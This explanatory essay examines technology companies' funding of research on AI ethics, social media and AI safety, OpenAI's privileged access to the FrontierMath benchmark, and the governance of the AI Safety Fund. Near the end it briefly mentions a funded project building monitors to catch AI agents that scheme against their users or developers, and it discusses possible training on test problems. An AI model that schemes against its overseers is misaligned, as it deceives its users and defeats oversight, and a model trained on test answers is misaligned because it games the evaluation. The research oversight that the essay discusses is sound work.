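Abdalla and Abdalla, who compared technology firms with tobacco companies, produced an early and often quoted count of technology companies' ties to researchers. They listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

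Forty-nine professors met that description. The brothers found enough funding information for 33 of them, and 19 of those, or 58%, had received money directly from one of the companies at some point in their careers. The share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, depending on how many of the other 16 had also taken company money.

Because the figure covers whole careers, a professor who won a single Google award long ago counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google today. The data therefore can't support Abdalla and Abdalla's statement that most AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". They found the same rate among AI professors in general (48 of 83), so there is no sign that companies had singled out those who study ethics. When they also counted past jobs, internships and company-funded doctoral study, the number of AI ethics professors with a tie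 rose to 32 of 33, so this broader measure is of little use for comparing tied researchers with independent ones.

Other writers have overstated these numbers. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* states that 84% of computer science professors receive some industry funding. This appears to be the brothers' figure for 148 professors at the four universities, and it includes people who had only worked for a company. The brothers also found that 10 of 17 commentary articles on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a past or present financial tie. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) describes that result as 59% of papers on the subject in "top AI journals".

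Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that academics at one conference rejected the Abdalla brothers' paper as "conspiratorial". Mohamed Abdalla told a Future of Life Institute podcast that he more often heard a different objection, that researchers know who pays them and can criticize the funder anyway. He answered that studies in other fields show funding has an effect even when researchers know about it. He also pointed out that Google had dismissed a critical report because its rival Oracle funded the group behind it. Google's reaction shows that the company considers funding relevant when it comes from a competitor, but not that anyone's work on AI ethics was biased.

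The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raised a stronger objection in a comment on the Princeton CITP post. He saw no evidence that companies controlled the research agenda, and suggested that academics might instead be setting the companies' agendas, because companies had hired so many professors. He also argued that universities, companies and governments share many technical goals, such as making models more secure. Company funding for research on those shared goals doesn't divert researchers. But Dietterich made an exception for research on who gains and loses power from AI, where he wrote that academics must act as a counterweight to companies, and that universities accepting company money must make clear that the funder has no say in the detailed direction of the work.

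In VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*, Rediet Abebe, a co-founder of the group Black in AI, granted that one person might keep funding separate from their work. But if many people take money from the same source, she said, "in aggregate there's going to be an influence". To test her claim, researchers would need to look at what a whole field publishes, which the brothers did not do when they counted professors.

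### Social media papers in leading journals

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt so far to trace these ties, in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They collected 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each author, they recorded any years in which that author received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or published with one of their employees. They used a public database of publications and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand against other sources.

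They counted a paper as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had a link within the period for which the journal asks authors to declare competing interests. They give this period as three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. An author whose Meta grant ended four and a half years ago would therefore have to declare it in *Science* but not in the other two.

| Evidence of a tie | Share of the 295 papers | 95% credible interval |
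|---|---|---|
| An author worked for a company | 8% | 5% to 12% |
| The authors declared a competing interest | 13% | 10% to 17% |
| Any tie visible in the paper | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| A disclosable tie in public records | 49% | 43% to 55% |

More than half of the papers with ties to technology companies did not reveal them. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

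Past collaboration was the most common tie and also the weakest. Many scientists probably don't see a paper they once wrote with a Microsoft researcher as a conflict of interest. That doesn't fully explain the missing disclosures, though, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar mix of funding, employment and collaboration in papers that disclosed their ties and papers that didn't. They also found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

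Medical authors also leave a great deal out of their disclosures, even though medicine has had disclosure rules for much longer. *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments*, by Mesa, reports on an analysis of 62 clinical trials published in two leading medical journals in 2017, which found that 81% of authors had failed to disclose industry payments. The social media researchers may therefore be no more secretive than other scientists.

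Half the papers had a tie but only 21% of the authors did, because a paper needs only one author with a tie to count. If each member of a four-person team had a one-in-five chance of a tie, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of them had one. Meta had links to 14% of the authors, Google to 8%, Microsoft to 6% and X to 1%.

Company support was also highly concentrated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had funding from, or collaborated with, each company, so a year with two companies counted as two "company-years". The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total, and one author had 33 company-years. Some concentration was inevitable because only a fifth of authors had any ties. If those authors had all had equal support, the top tenth would still have accounted for almost half. The measure counts years instead of dollars, so a small grant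 counts as much as a large one.

The most prominent researchers were the most likely to have ties. Authors with three or more of these papers probably had ties, and authors with six or more almost always did. A journal seeking an experienced, independent reviewer for a paper on social media therefore has few people to ask.

### Editors and reviewers

Journals generally expect editors and reviewers to declare competing interests and to withdraw where necessary. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who edited 167 of the papers. Of these editors, 34% had a disclosable tie, compared with 21% of authors, and editors who handled more papers on social media were more likely to have one. Editors with recent ties handled 35% of the 167 papers. None of the published papers mentioned those ties, although the editors may have told the journals privately.

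Editors should also not handle papers by their recent co-authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with company ties did so in 11% of the papers they handled, and found no such case among the other editors. This is a conflict of interest even without company money, and it shows how a small circle of well-connected researchers can end up judging one another's work.

Reviewers are harder to study because most stay anonymous, but in 49 of the papers the journal named reviewers who had agreed to be named, 82 in all. Of these, 29.9% had ties recent enough to declare. They may have told the editor about these ties, but again the journal did not publish them.

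Similar concerns have come up in research on AI ethics. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites earlier work that found conflicts of interest in peer review at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. One respondent to a survey of the FAccT community for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) asked the organizers to "implement stricter funding disclosures" and to limit corporate researchers' role on the organizing committee. Others thought the conference should find a way for the many good researchers in industry to contribute.

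The public sources that Bak-Coleman and colleagues used for authors included only 14% of the years in which editors' CVs showed company funding. The 49% figure is therefore probably too low, although many of the missing years may belong to researchers already counted because of another tie.

### How many papers have a tie somewhere

Bak-Coleman and colleagues combined these results to estimate that 79.9% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a disclosable tie. Of the 295 papers, 194 (66%) had an author or editor with a known tie. For the other 101, they assumed that each paper had two reviewers and that anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate as named ones.

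A simple calculation comes close to the published estimate. If 29.9% of reviewers have a tie, 70.1% do not, and the chance that neither of two reviewers has one is 0.701 × 0.701, or about 49%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 51%, which adds about 51 papers to the 194, for a total of 245, or 83% of the 295. This is slightly above the published estimate but within its 95% credible interval of 74% to 85%.

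The weak point is the assumption that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named. Its effect is limited because most of the total comes from known ties. If anonymous reviewers had ties half as often as named ones, the simple calculation would still give about 75%.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude from the estimate that at most one paper in five is likely to be free of industry influence, which is harder to accept than the estimate itself. Under their definition, a paper critical of Facebook has a tie if one of its reviewers published with a Microsoft researcher three years earlier. They reason that a study of a competitor's product would still call for disclosure, and this is a sensible disclosure rule. But while readers might want to know about the conflict of interest in this example, it isn't evidence that a company influenced the paper. The 79.9% figure measures how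 common connections to these companies are, and provides little evidence of how much of the work the companies affected.

### Which topics had more ties

Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for agenda bias by grouping papers that cited many of the same works. The five groups covered misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. If company ties were unrelated to topic, each group would have a similar share of papers with ties.

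Ties to technology companies were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, which often tests why people pass on false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which deals more with how networks are structured and behave. The misinformation group also had nearly twice as many papers as the platform dynamics group, but about half as many citations per paper. This pattern would suit the companies, because research on users' choices draws attention away from the design of the platforms.

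Mental health doesn't fit this explanation as well. A finding that social media harms teenagers could be very costly for Meta, yet ties were about as common in mental health research as across the whole set. Companies may have steered researchers away from some sensitive topics but not others, or the difference between the groups may have another cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether ties changed what scientists studied or the pattern is a selection effect. They also compared only broad topics, so two papers on misinformation could reach opposite conclusions about Facebook and still count as the same kind of research.

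Papers with ties to technology companies received roughly twice as much attention as other papers, including citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. Access to better data, company publicity or the prominence of the researchers companies choose to work with might explain the difference.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors point out. Results from a few famous journals may not apply to more specialized ones. Public records don't show consulting, shares or unrestricted gifts. The authors also kept their data private to protect the people in it, so outsiders can't check how they classified a particular researcher. They disclosed their own ties, which include a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 that listed Jevin West among its senior staff, and Microsoft's support for a research centre that West and Carl Bergstrom belong to.

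### AI conference papers

Gnewuch and Ruas used a narrower definition, counting an AI paper as industry-funded only if its acknowledgements named a company as a funder. Their data covers 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. The industry-funded share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year they examined. They suggest that companies had begun to publish more of their work on their own websites and as preprints (papers posted before peer review).

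The study omits NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and ends just as ChatGPT appeared, so its figures are out of date. It also sorts papers into only three groups: industry-funded, funded by others, and without acknowledged funding. It has no separate category for papers with both company and government money, so it can't show whether co-funded research differs from research that a company funds alone.

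Between 2018 and 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. These medians are much more reliable than the claim in Gnewuch and Ruas's abstract that 12% of industry-funded papers achieved high citation rates, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. They calculated those percentages by dividing each group's h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each, by the number of papers in the group. If a group doubles in size with papers of the same quality, its h5-index rises but doesn't double, because the number of citations required rises too. The ratio therefore favours small groups, and the industry-funded group was by far the smallest.

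Funding also explains less of the difference in citations than Gnewuch and Ruas suggest. They report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and interpret it as 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, just under 2%. Some of the remaining gap in citations may come from software that companies release and other researchers cite, such as Meta's PyTorch. Companies may also choose productive academics. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* cites a 2005 study that found industry-funded academics published more than others.

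The paper's title also refers to "greater insularity", meaning that industry-funded papers tend to cite one another. They did so slightly more than average, but papers in the other two groups cited their own group even more. The title's "larger recency bias" is real but tiny. The works that industry-funded papers cited were 4.79 years old on average, about seven weeks newer than the 4.92-year average for papers with other funding.

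Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. They looked at authors' employers, not funders, and counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if any author worked for a company. By this definition, 27.65% of the papers had one, and the share exceeded a third in 2024. Over the whole period, the share was 32% at ACL and 35% at EMNLP, the two most prominent conferences, compared with 18% at workshops.

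Gnewuch and Ruas included the same two conferences but found company funding in only 11% of language papers. The two studies cover different years, but most of the gap is probably due to their counting different things, since a company that employs an author need not be listed as a funder in the acknowledgements.

| Study | Who or what it covers | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
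| Abdalla and Abdalla | 33 AI ethics professors | A company grant or award at any time | 58% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 social media papers | An author's funding, job or joint work within the journal's disclosure period | 49% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 language-technology papers | An author who works for a company | 27.65% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 AI conference papers | A company among the acknowledged funders | About 10% |

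The table does not show which fields depend most on companies. An author's job at Google is also a different problem from an undeclared Google grant, because readers can see the job on the first page. Bosten and Kleinberg take no position on whether the ties they found did any harm. They recommend a mandatory conflict-of-interest statement, which the Association for Computational Linguistics, the body behind ACL and EMNLP, did not require. NeurIPS had asked authors to state financial conflicts since 2020, according to VentureBeat.

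### Counts of AI safety research

Nobody appears to have published a count of who funds AI safety papers. The nearest substitute, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compares papers by where their authors work. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. Strauss, Moure and colleagues used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

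Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The companies' papers concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. University researchers did most of the work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about research on what happens after a model's release. They searched titles and abstracts for terms related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and similar risks, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They accuse the companies of severe neglect, but the universities' share was only slightly higher. Safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' research (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

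Individual topics are more informative, although the numbers are small. After adjustment for authorship, the universities had 53 papers on misinformation and the companies had 8. On false or inaccurate output, such as invented facts and coding errors, the universities had 28 and the companies had 24, even though the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Company researchers gave relatively more attention to faults that make a product less useful to customers, and less to harms that fall mainly on other people.

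This shows what companies choose to study themselves, but it shows little about the effect of their grants, because Strauss and colleagues counted company-funded university papers as university papers. The sample also has gaps. The publication database had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website, and they noticed that one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations was missing. Research that companies decided not to publish is missing too, and they cite reports that Google DeepMind had started withholding research for competitive reasons.

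*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 AI safety papers with a similar number on AI ethics. It covered the problems that the two fields study and left differences in institutions and incentives to other researchers. Researchers could trace the funding of the same papers, but this would be harder than for social media research. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of the newest work appears as preprints or blog posts, where no journal requires a disclosure. Authors may also leave out in-kind support because they don't think of it as funding.

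Some authors voluntarily disclose conflicts of interest in detail. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) states that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular, a security company whose researchers helped design the study. Readers therefore know which recommendations to examine most closely, which they could not learn from a list of employers alone.

Surveys can add information that papers leave out. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about why the field does so few studies with human participants. The main obstacles were practical, including a lack of time, money and access to participants. Resources therefore affect which studies these researchers carry out, whether or not the resources come from a company.

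### Testing whether ties change research

None of these studies recorded whether a paper's findings favored a company, so they cannot detect a funding effect like the one in drug trials. They can show that ties are common, that authors often fail to disclose them, and that papers with ties differ in topic and receive more citations. Those differences could arise because company money changed the research, because of a selection effect, or because prominent researchers attract both citations and company offers.

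Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing each author's work before and after they join a company. This would control for lasting differences between people, but a researcher might join a company because their interests had already changed.

A co-funded programme could allow a better test if it kept its reviewers' scores. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant should be similar to those who narrowly won one. If the winners later published less about the company's failures, the grant would be the most likely reason. Researchers could then make the same comparison in a programme with only public money, to see whether the company's contribution caused the difference.

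## FrontierMath, a test paid for by a company it measured

Publication records rarely show what a company got for its money, even when they can show that authors left out a tie to it. For FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, the main terms eventually became public. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, made the test with money from OpenAI. OpenAI then announced a record score on it before most people knew about the funding. FrontierMath measures ability, but safety tests raise the same questions about who pays for them and who sees them first.

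According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the test consists of hundreds of original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. It gets a point for a correct answer, regardless of method. A model whose training data included the answer could therefore score without doing any mathematics, so Epoch published only a handful of the problems and kept the rest secret.

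### A record score and a late acknowledgement

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in a November 2024 paper that did not mention OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and earlier models could solve no more than 2% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2%. Epoch added a note to the paper the same day, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The note did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the problems or that it had copies of them.

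In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained publicly that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role, and many had assumed that only Epoch would use their work. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said OpenAI's exclusive access had unsettled several of them, according to AIChief's *AI benchmarking group faces criticism over OpenAI funding transparency*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to be open about OpenAI's role. In Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, the AI critic Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of staging the o3 presentation to make the company look closer to human-level AI than it was.

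### What OpenAI had bought

Epoch set out most of the terms later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Besiroglu had already described the promise about training.

| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned |
| OpenAI's access | All the problems, and all the solutions except those to a planned set of 50 |
| Testing | Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results |
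| Sharing problems with others | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Naming OpenAI in public | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| Telling contributors that an AI company was paying | Allowed |
| Training on the problems | OpenAI promised verbally not to |

Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement, so OpenAI decided when the public would find out. But the contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch mostly didn't. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who asked. Some of the secrecy was Epoch's own fault, although early coverage mostly blamed OpenAI's contract.

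OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems, apart from a pilot that the investor Nat Friedman funded. The test was therefore not co-funded in the usual sense, and no government or philanthropy was in a position to object to the terms.

The economist Paul Romer attacked the plan for the 50 held-back problems, under which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that the company could pay other mathematicians to solve them. He compared OpenAI to a rich student who sees the exam questions early and hires help with the answers, while the other students see them on the day. His objection doesn't depend on whether OpenAI would have done this, because a held-back set is supposed to let outsiders check a score without trusting the company, and this one still required some trust.

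### Did OpenAI train on the test?

By the end of January 2025, nobody disputed that Epoch had disclosed the funding late or that OpenAI had access its competitors lacked. Some people also suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, but this was unproven. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied it and wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed o3's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems, which it was still preparing.

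OpenAI could also have gained from the problems without training on them. It could have tested many versions of a model and reported only the highest score. But if twenty versions each had a true solve rate of 10% on 300 problems, the best would score about 13% on average, so picking the luckiest version could not have raised a model's score from 2% to 25%. Frequent testing is probably more useful for learning which training methods work. That would produce real improvement, but competitors could not improve their models in the same way.

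Epoch published its own measurement of o3 on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model. o3 scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Both the model and the test had changed since OpenAI's test in December. The version OpenAI tested then used more computing power than the one it released. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), given the model more computing time per problem, or tested it on a different subset of problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

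The gap between 25% and 10% is therefore weak evidence of cheating. OpenAI already had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so memorized answers would probably have raised both scores. But the episode shows how much a company can gain by testing its own model first. OpenAI chose the most favourable setup, led with the higher number, and received all the press coverage for four months.

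A better check is to compare a model's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its score on problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. Epoch has done this for several later OpenAI models. By then the test had a harder section, Tier 4, beyond the original Tiers 1–3. The figures below come from *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, all by Epoch.

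| Model | Section | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what memorized answers would produce. But the three results are not independent, because the models took the same 48 problems, and the held-back ones may just be easier. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch did not find this difference statistically significant. But with only 53 problems held back, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 25 points, so a modest advantage from OpenAI's access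 could easily go undetected.

Epoch could account for the difference in difficulty by making the same comparison for other companies' models. If Google's and Anthropic's models showed the same gaps, the gaps would come from the problems and not from OpenAI's access. These figures can't establish what happened with o3, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI's later scores depend mainly on leaked answers.

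### Epoch's reforms

In June 2025 Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies access on equal terms, and, before each release, tell contributors and the public who was paying.

Epoch has kept the promise about disclosure fairly well. Its main pages on FrontierMath mention OpenAI's funding, and its posts about new OpenAI scores specify which problems and solutions the company has. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its donors and clients and discloses that Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. The list gives dollar amounts for most donations but none for commissioned work. It shows that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy, has given Epoch about $48 million since 2022 and that OpenAI has commissioned three projects,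 but readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI's payments are large enough that losing them would affect Epoch.

The promises about ownership and access came too late for Tier 4, which OpenAI had already commissioned. OpenAI again received exclusive access to part of the set, but the terms were better than before because Epoch kept 20 of the 50 problems to itself, including the questions, as Epoch AI (2026) reported in its review of the previous year. This resolves Romer's objection for those 20 problems, though OpenAI still had every question in Tiers 1–3.

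Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In May 2026, a year and a half after the launch, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test. Outside mathematicians could have caught many of these errors if they had been able to read the problems. OpenAI was the only outside company that could read most of them, and Epoch lists it as a client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. Correcting a faulty answer should help any model that solves the problem, so the work need not have favoured OpenAI, but its competitors had no way to check.

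### Results that OpenAI would not welcome

Epoch's published results give some indication of whether the money has made it reluctant to criticize OpenAI. In November 2026, Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch graded this work by hand, so a grader who wanted to please OpenAI would have had many chances to narrow the gap.

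This is a point in Epoch's favour, but one result can't show that its judgements are unbiased. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a tie at 65% between the two companies' previous models. The change between the two reports may simply reflect a better new model from Anthropic. Nobody knows what gap Epoch would have found if it had never worked for OpenAI. Epoch has also worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so a result that disappoints one client may please another.

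Other Epoch results are mixed. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's model first on Epoch's overall index, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's model, but behind Anthropic's on software engineering, with 164 to 167. Either an honest tester or one leaning slightly towards OpenAI would produce a mixture like this. To detect a lean, researchers would need to compare Epoch's rankings of many models with those of testers that OpenAI has never paid, as Oostrom compared drug trials with different funders.

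Low scores are also a mild form of criticism. Epoch would need more courage to accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise about training, and nothing in the public record shows that Epoch has ever had reason to do so. Sevilla's remark about diminished confidence is probably the closest Epoch has come to such an accusation, and it concerned an arrangement Epoch had accepted.

### Disclosure and access

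If Epoch had named OpenAI as the funder in November 2024, the mathematicians could have decided whether to work for it, and some might have refused or asked for more money. Journalists could have mentioned the funding in their first reports on o3, and readers could have treated its 25% score with more caution, though people do not always respond to a disclosure that way. The contract allowed Epoch to say that an unnamed AI company was paying, and even that would have let contributors ask who would see their work.

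Even with disclosure, OpenAI could have tested its models in private, chosen when to announce a score, and relied on a verbal promise that outsiders could not check. A written promise would have given Epoch a stronger legal claim, but Epoch would still have struggled to detect a breach. Only a change in access could fix this, either by keeping the problems from OpenAI or by giving its competitors the same ones. Both remedies are incomplete, because Epoch has to send the questions to any model it tests, usually on the developer's own computers, and if every company has the answers, they can all train on them.

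Epoch's more recent mathematics tests partly avoid the problem because there are no answers yet for a funder to leak or memorize. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 questions that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI advertises a score of 98% on the old Tier 4 in *GPT-6 Astra*, so that test can no longer distinguish the best models.

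Few safety tests could work this way. A computer can check a proof that no human has seen, but it can't check in the same way whether a model would deceive its users. Evaluators have to write scenarios and decide what counts as good behaviour, and they would still need to keep the scenarios secret from the developer.

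## Two pooled funds for AI safety research

OpenAI could dictate most of the terms for FrontierMath because it paid for nearly all of the original problems. A pooled fund should make this harder, since no single company pays for everything. AI companies have paid into two such funds for safety research. Four of them started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with help from philanthropies, and the UK government's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in 2025 with help from companies, philanthropies and other governments. The Alignment Project's written rules against company influence were in some respects looser than the AI Safety Fund's, even though a government institute started it.

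### A fund started by four companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded earlier that year. They and four philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The donors were the Packard and McGovern foundations, both based in the US, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The Forum published only the total, so outsiders can't tell whether the donors gave enough to offset the companies' influence.

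The companies had promised the White House in 2023 to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. This gave the companies a reason to keep some distance from the fund, because one they obviously controlled would not have convinced anyone that they had kept the promise.

The Meridian Institute, a US non-profit, agreed to administer the fund with support from an advisory committee of outside experts, people with grantmaking experience and "experts from AI companies". In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the institute described its work as a partnership with the Forum that would draw on the member companies' expertise.

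This was a weaker firewall than the one around NSF's fairness programme, where Amazon saw only summary figures about the proposals. Meridian had a good reason to consult company staff, who probably knew more than most outsiders about testing an advanced model for dangerous abilities, but advising on which tests are worth funding helps set the agenda. The Forum's announcement did not name the committee's members or specify whether they would see individual proposals.

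The fund's first round was by invitation only. Its grants went to "solicited grantees" who were working on ways to evaluate advanced models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024). Twelve recipients shared $4 million. Invitations save time, but they exclude researchers whom the organizers don't know or don't like. Combined with company advisers, they also leave a lot of room for the selection effect that Holman and Bruner described.

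In the open second round, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on cybersecurity, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Reviewers would judge proposals on criteria including likely impact, feasibility and relevance, and applicants had to plan how other researchers would check their findings. The fund said it was "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of them would not rule out an award. It made the same promise in its call for research on AI agents and synthetic media.

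That promise is the clearest protection for critics in either fund's documents, though it covers only the review of applications. A grantee who hoped for another award could still hold back criticism. Rejected applicants also had no obvious way to check whether reviewers had kept the promise.

The AI Safety Fund's rules on what researchers could study probably affected more projects. In its first round, the fund paid only for research on versions of models that companies had already released, and its cybersecurity and agent calls kept a similar requirement. Its biosecurity call also allowed research on specialized software for designing proteins and other biological parts. The restriction was practical because researchers usually can't get unreleased models, but it also made the fund unlikely to pay for research that would delay a launch or examine how companies use their most capable models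 internally.

### The companies' own body takes over

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began managing the fund directly. Member companies pay for the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four have job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. The Forum says it does not lobby, but these four members' jobs at their companies involve defending company interests with governments.

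The fund therefore lost its outside administrator partway through a grant round. Applications had closed in January 2025, under Meridian, and the Forum awarded the grants in November. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the 11 winners were chosen from more than 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process". It does not name the reviewers or state whether they had finished before the handover. If Meridian's reviewers had already ranked the proposals, the change of manager may not have affected the awards.

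Nothing suggests that the companies engineered the change, since Meridian was winding down. But they could have looked for another outside administrator, such as a university or a community foundation. The Forum has not repeated the promise to critics in its public statements about the fund since the handover. The change makes the fund look less independent, but its effect on the choice of projects is unknown because the only grants announced since then came from calls that Meridian had issued.

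### What the fund paid for

The second round totaled more than $5.2 million, an average of about $470,000 per grantee. Most of the projects test how AI systems could be misused. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is evaluating whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people perform cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, and the University of Illinois is measuring the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer. Other grantees study the agents' own behavior. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users or developers. The Forum listed synthetic content among the round's subjects, but none of the 11 project titles mentions it.

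The first round has produced two biosecurity tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images, and is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts that cover the steps of a bacterial attack. In December 2025 the Forum reported that the Nemesys dataset and papers were still awaiting an information hazard review, which checks whether publication would help someone do harm. The review is a sensible precaution for questions about biological weapons, but it can also keep research from the public, and the Forum has not disclosed who controls it.

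SecureBio and Nemesys both won grants again in the second round. This may simply be because their earlier work was good, as Meridian's criteria gave credit for a track record. But they got their first grants without open competition, so the fund's organizers helped build that record by choosing them.

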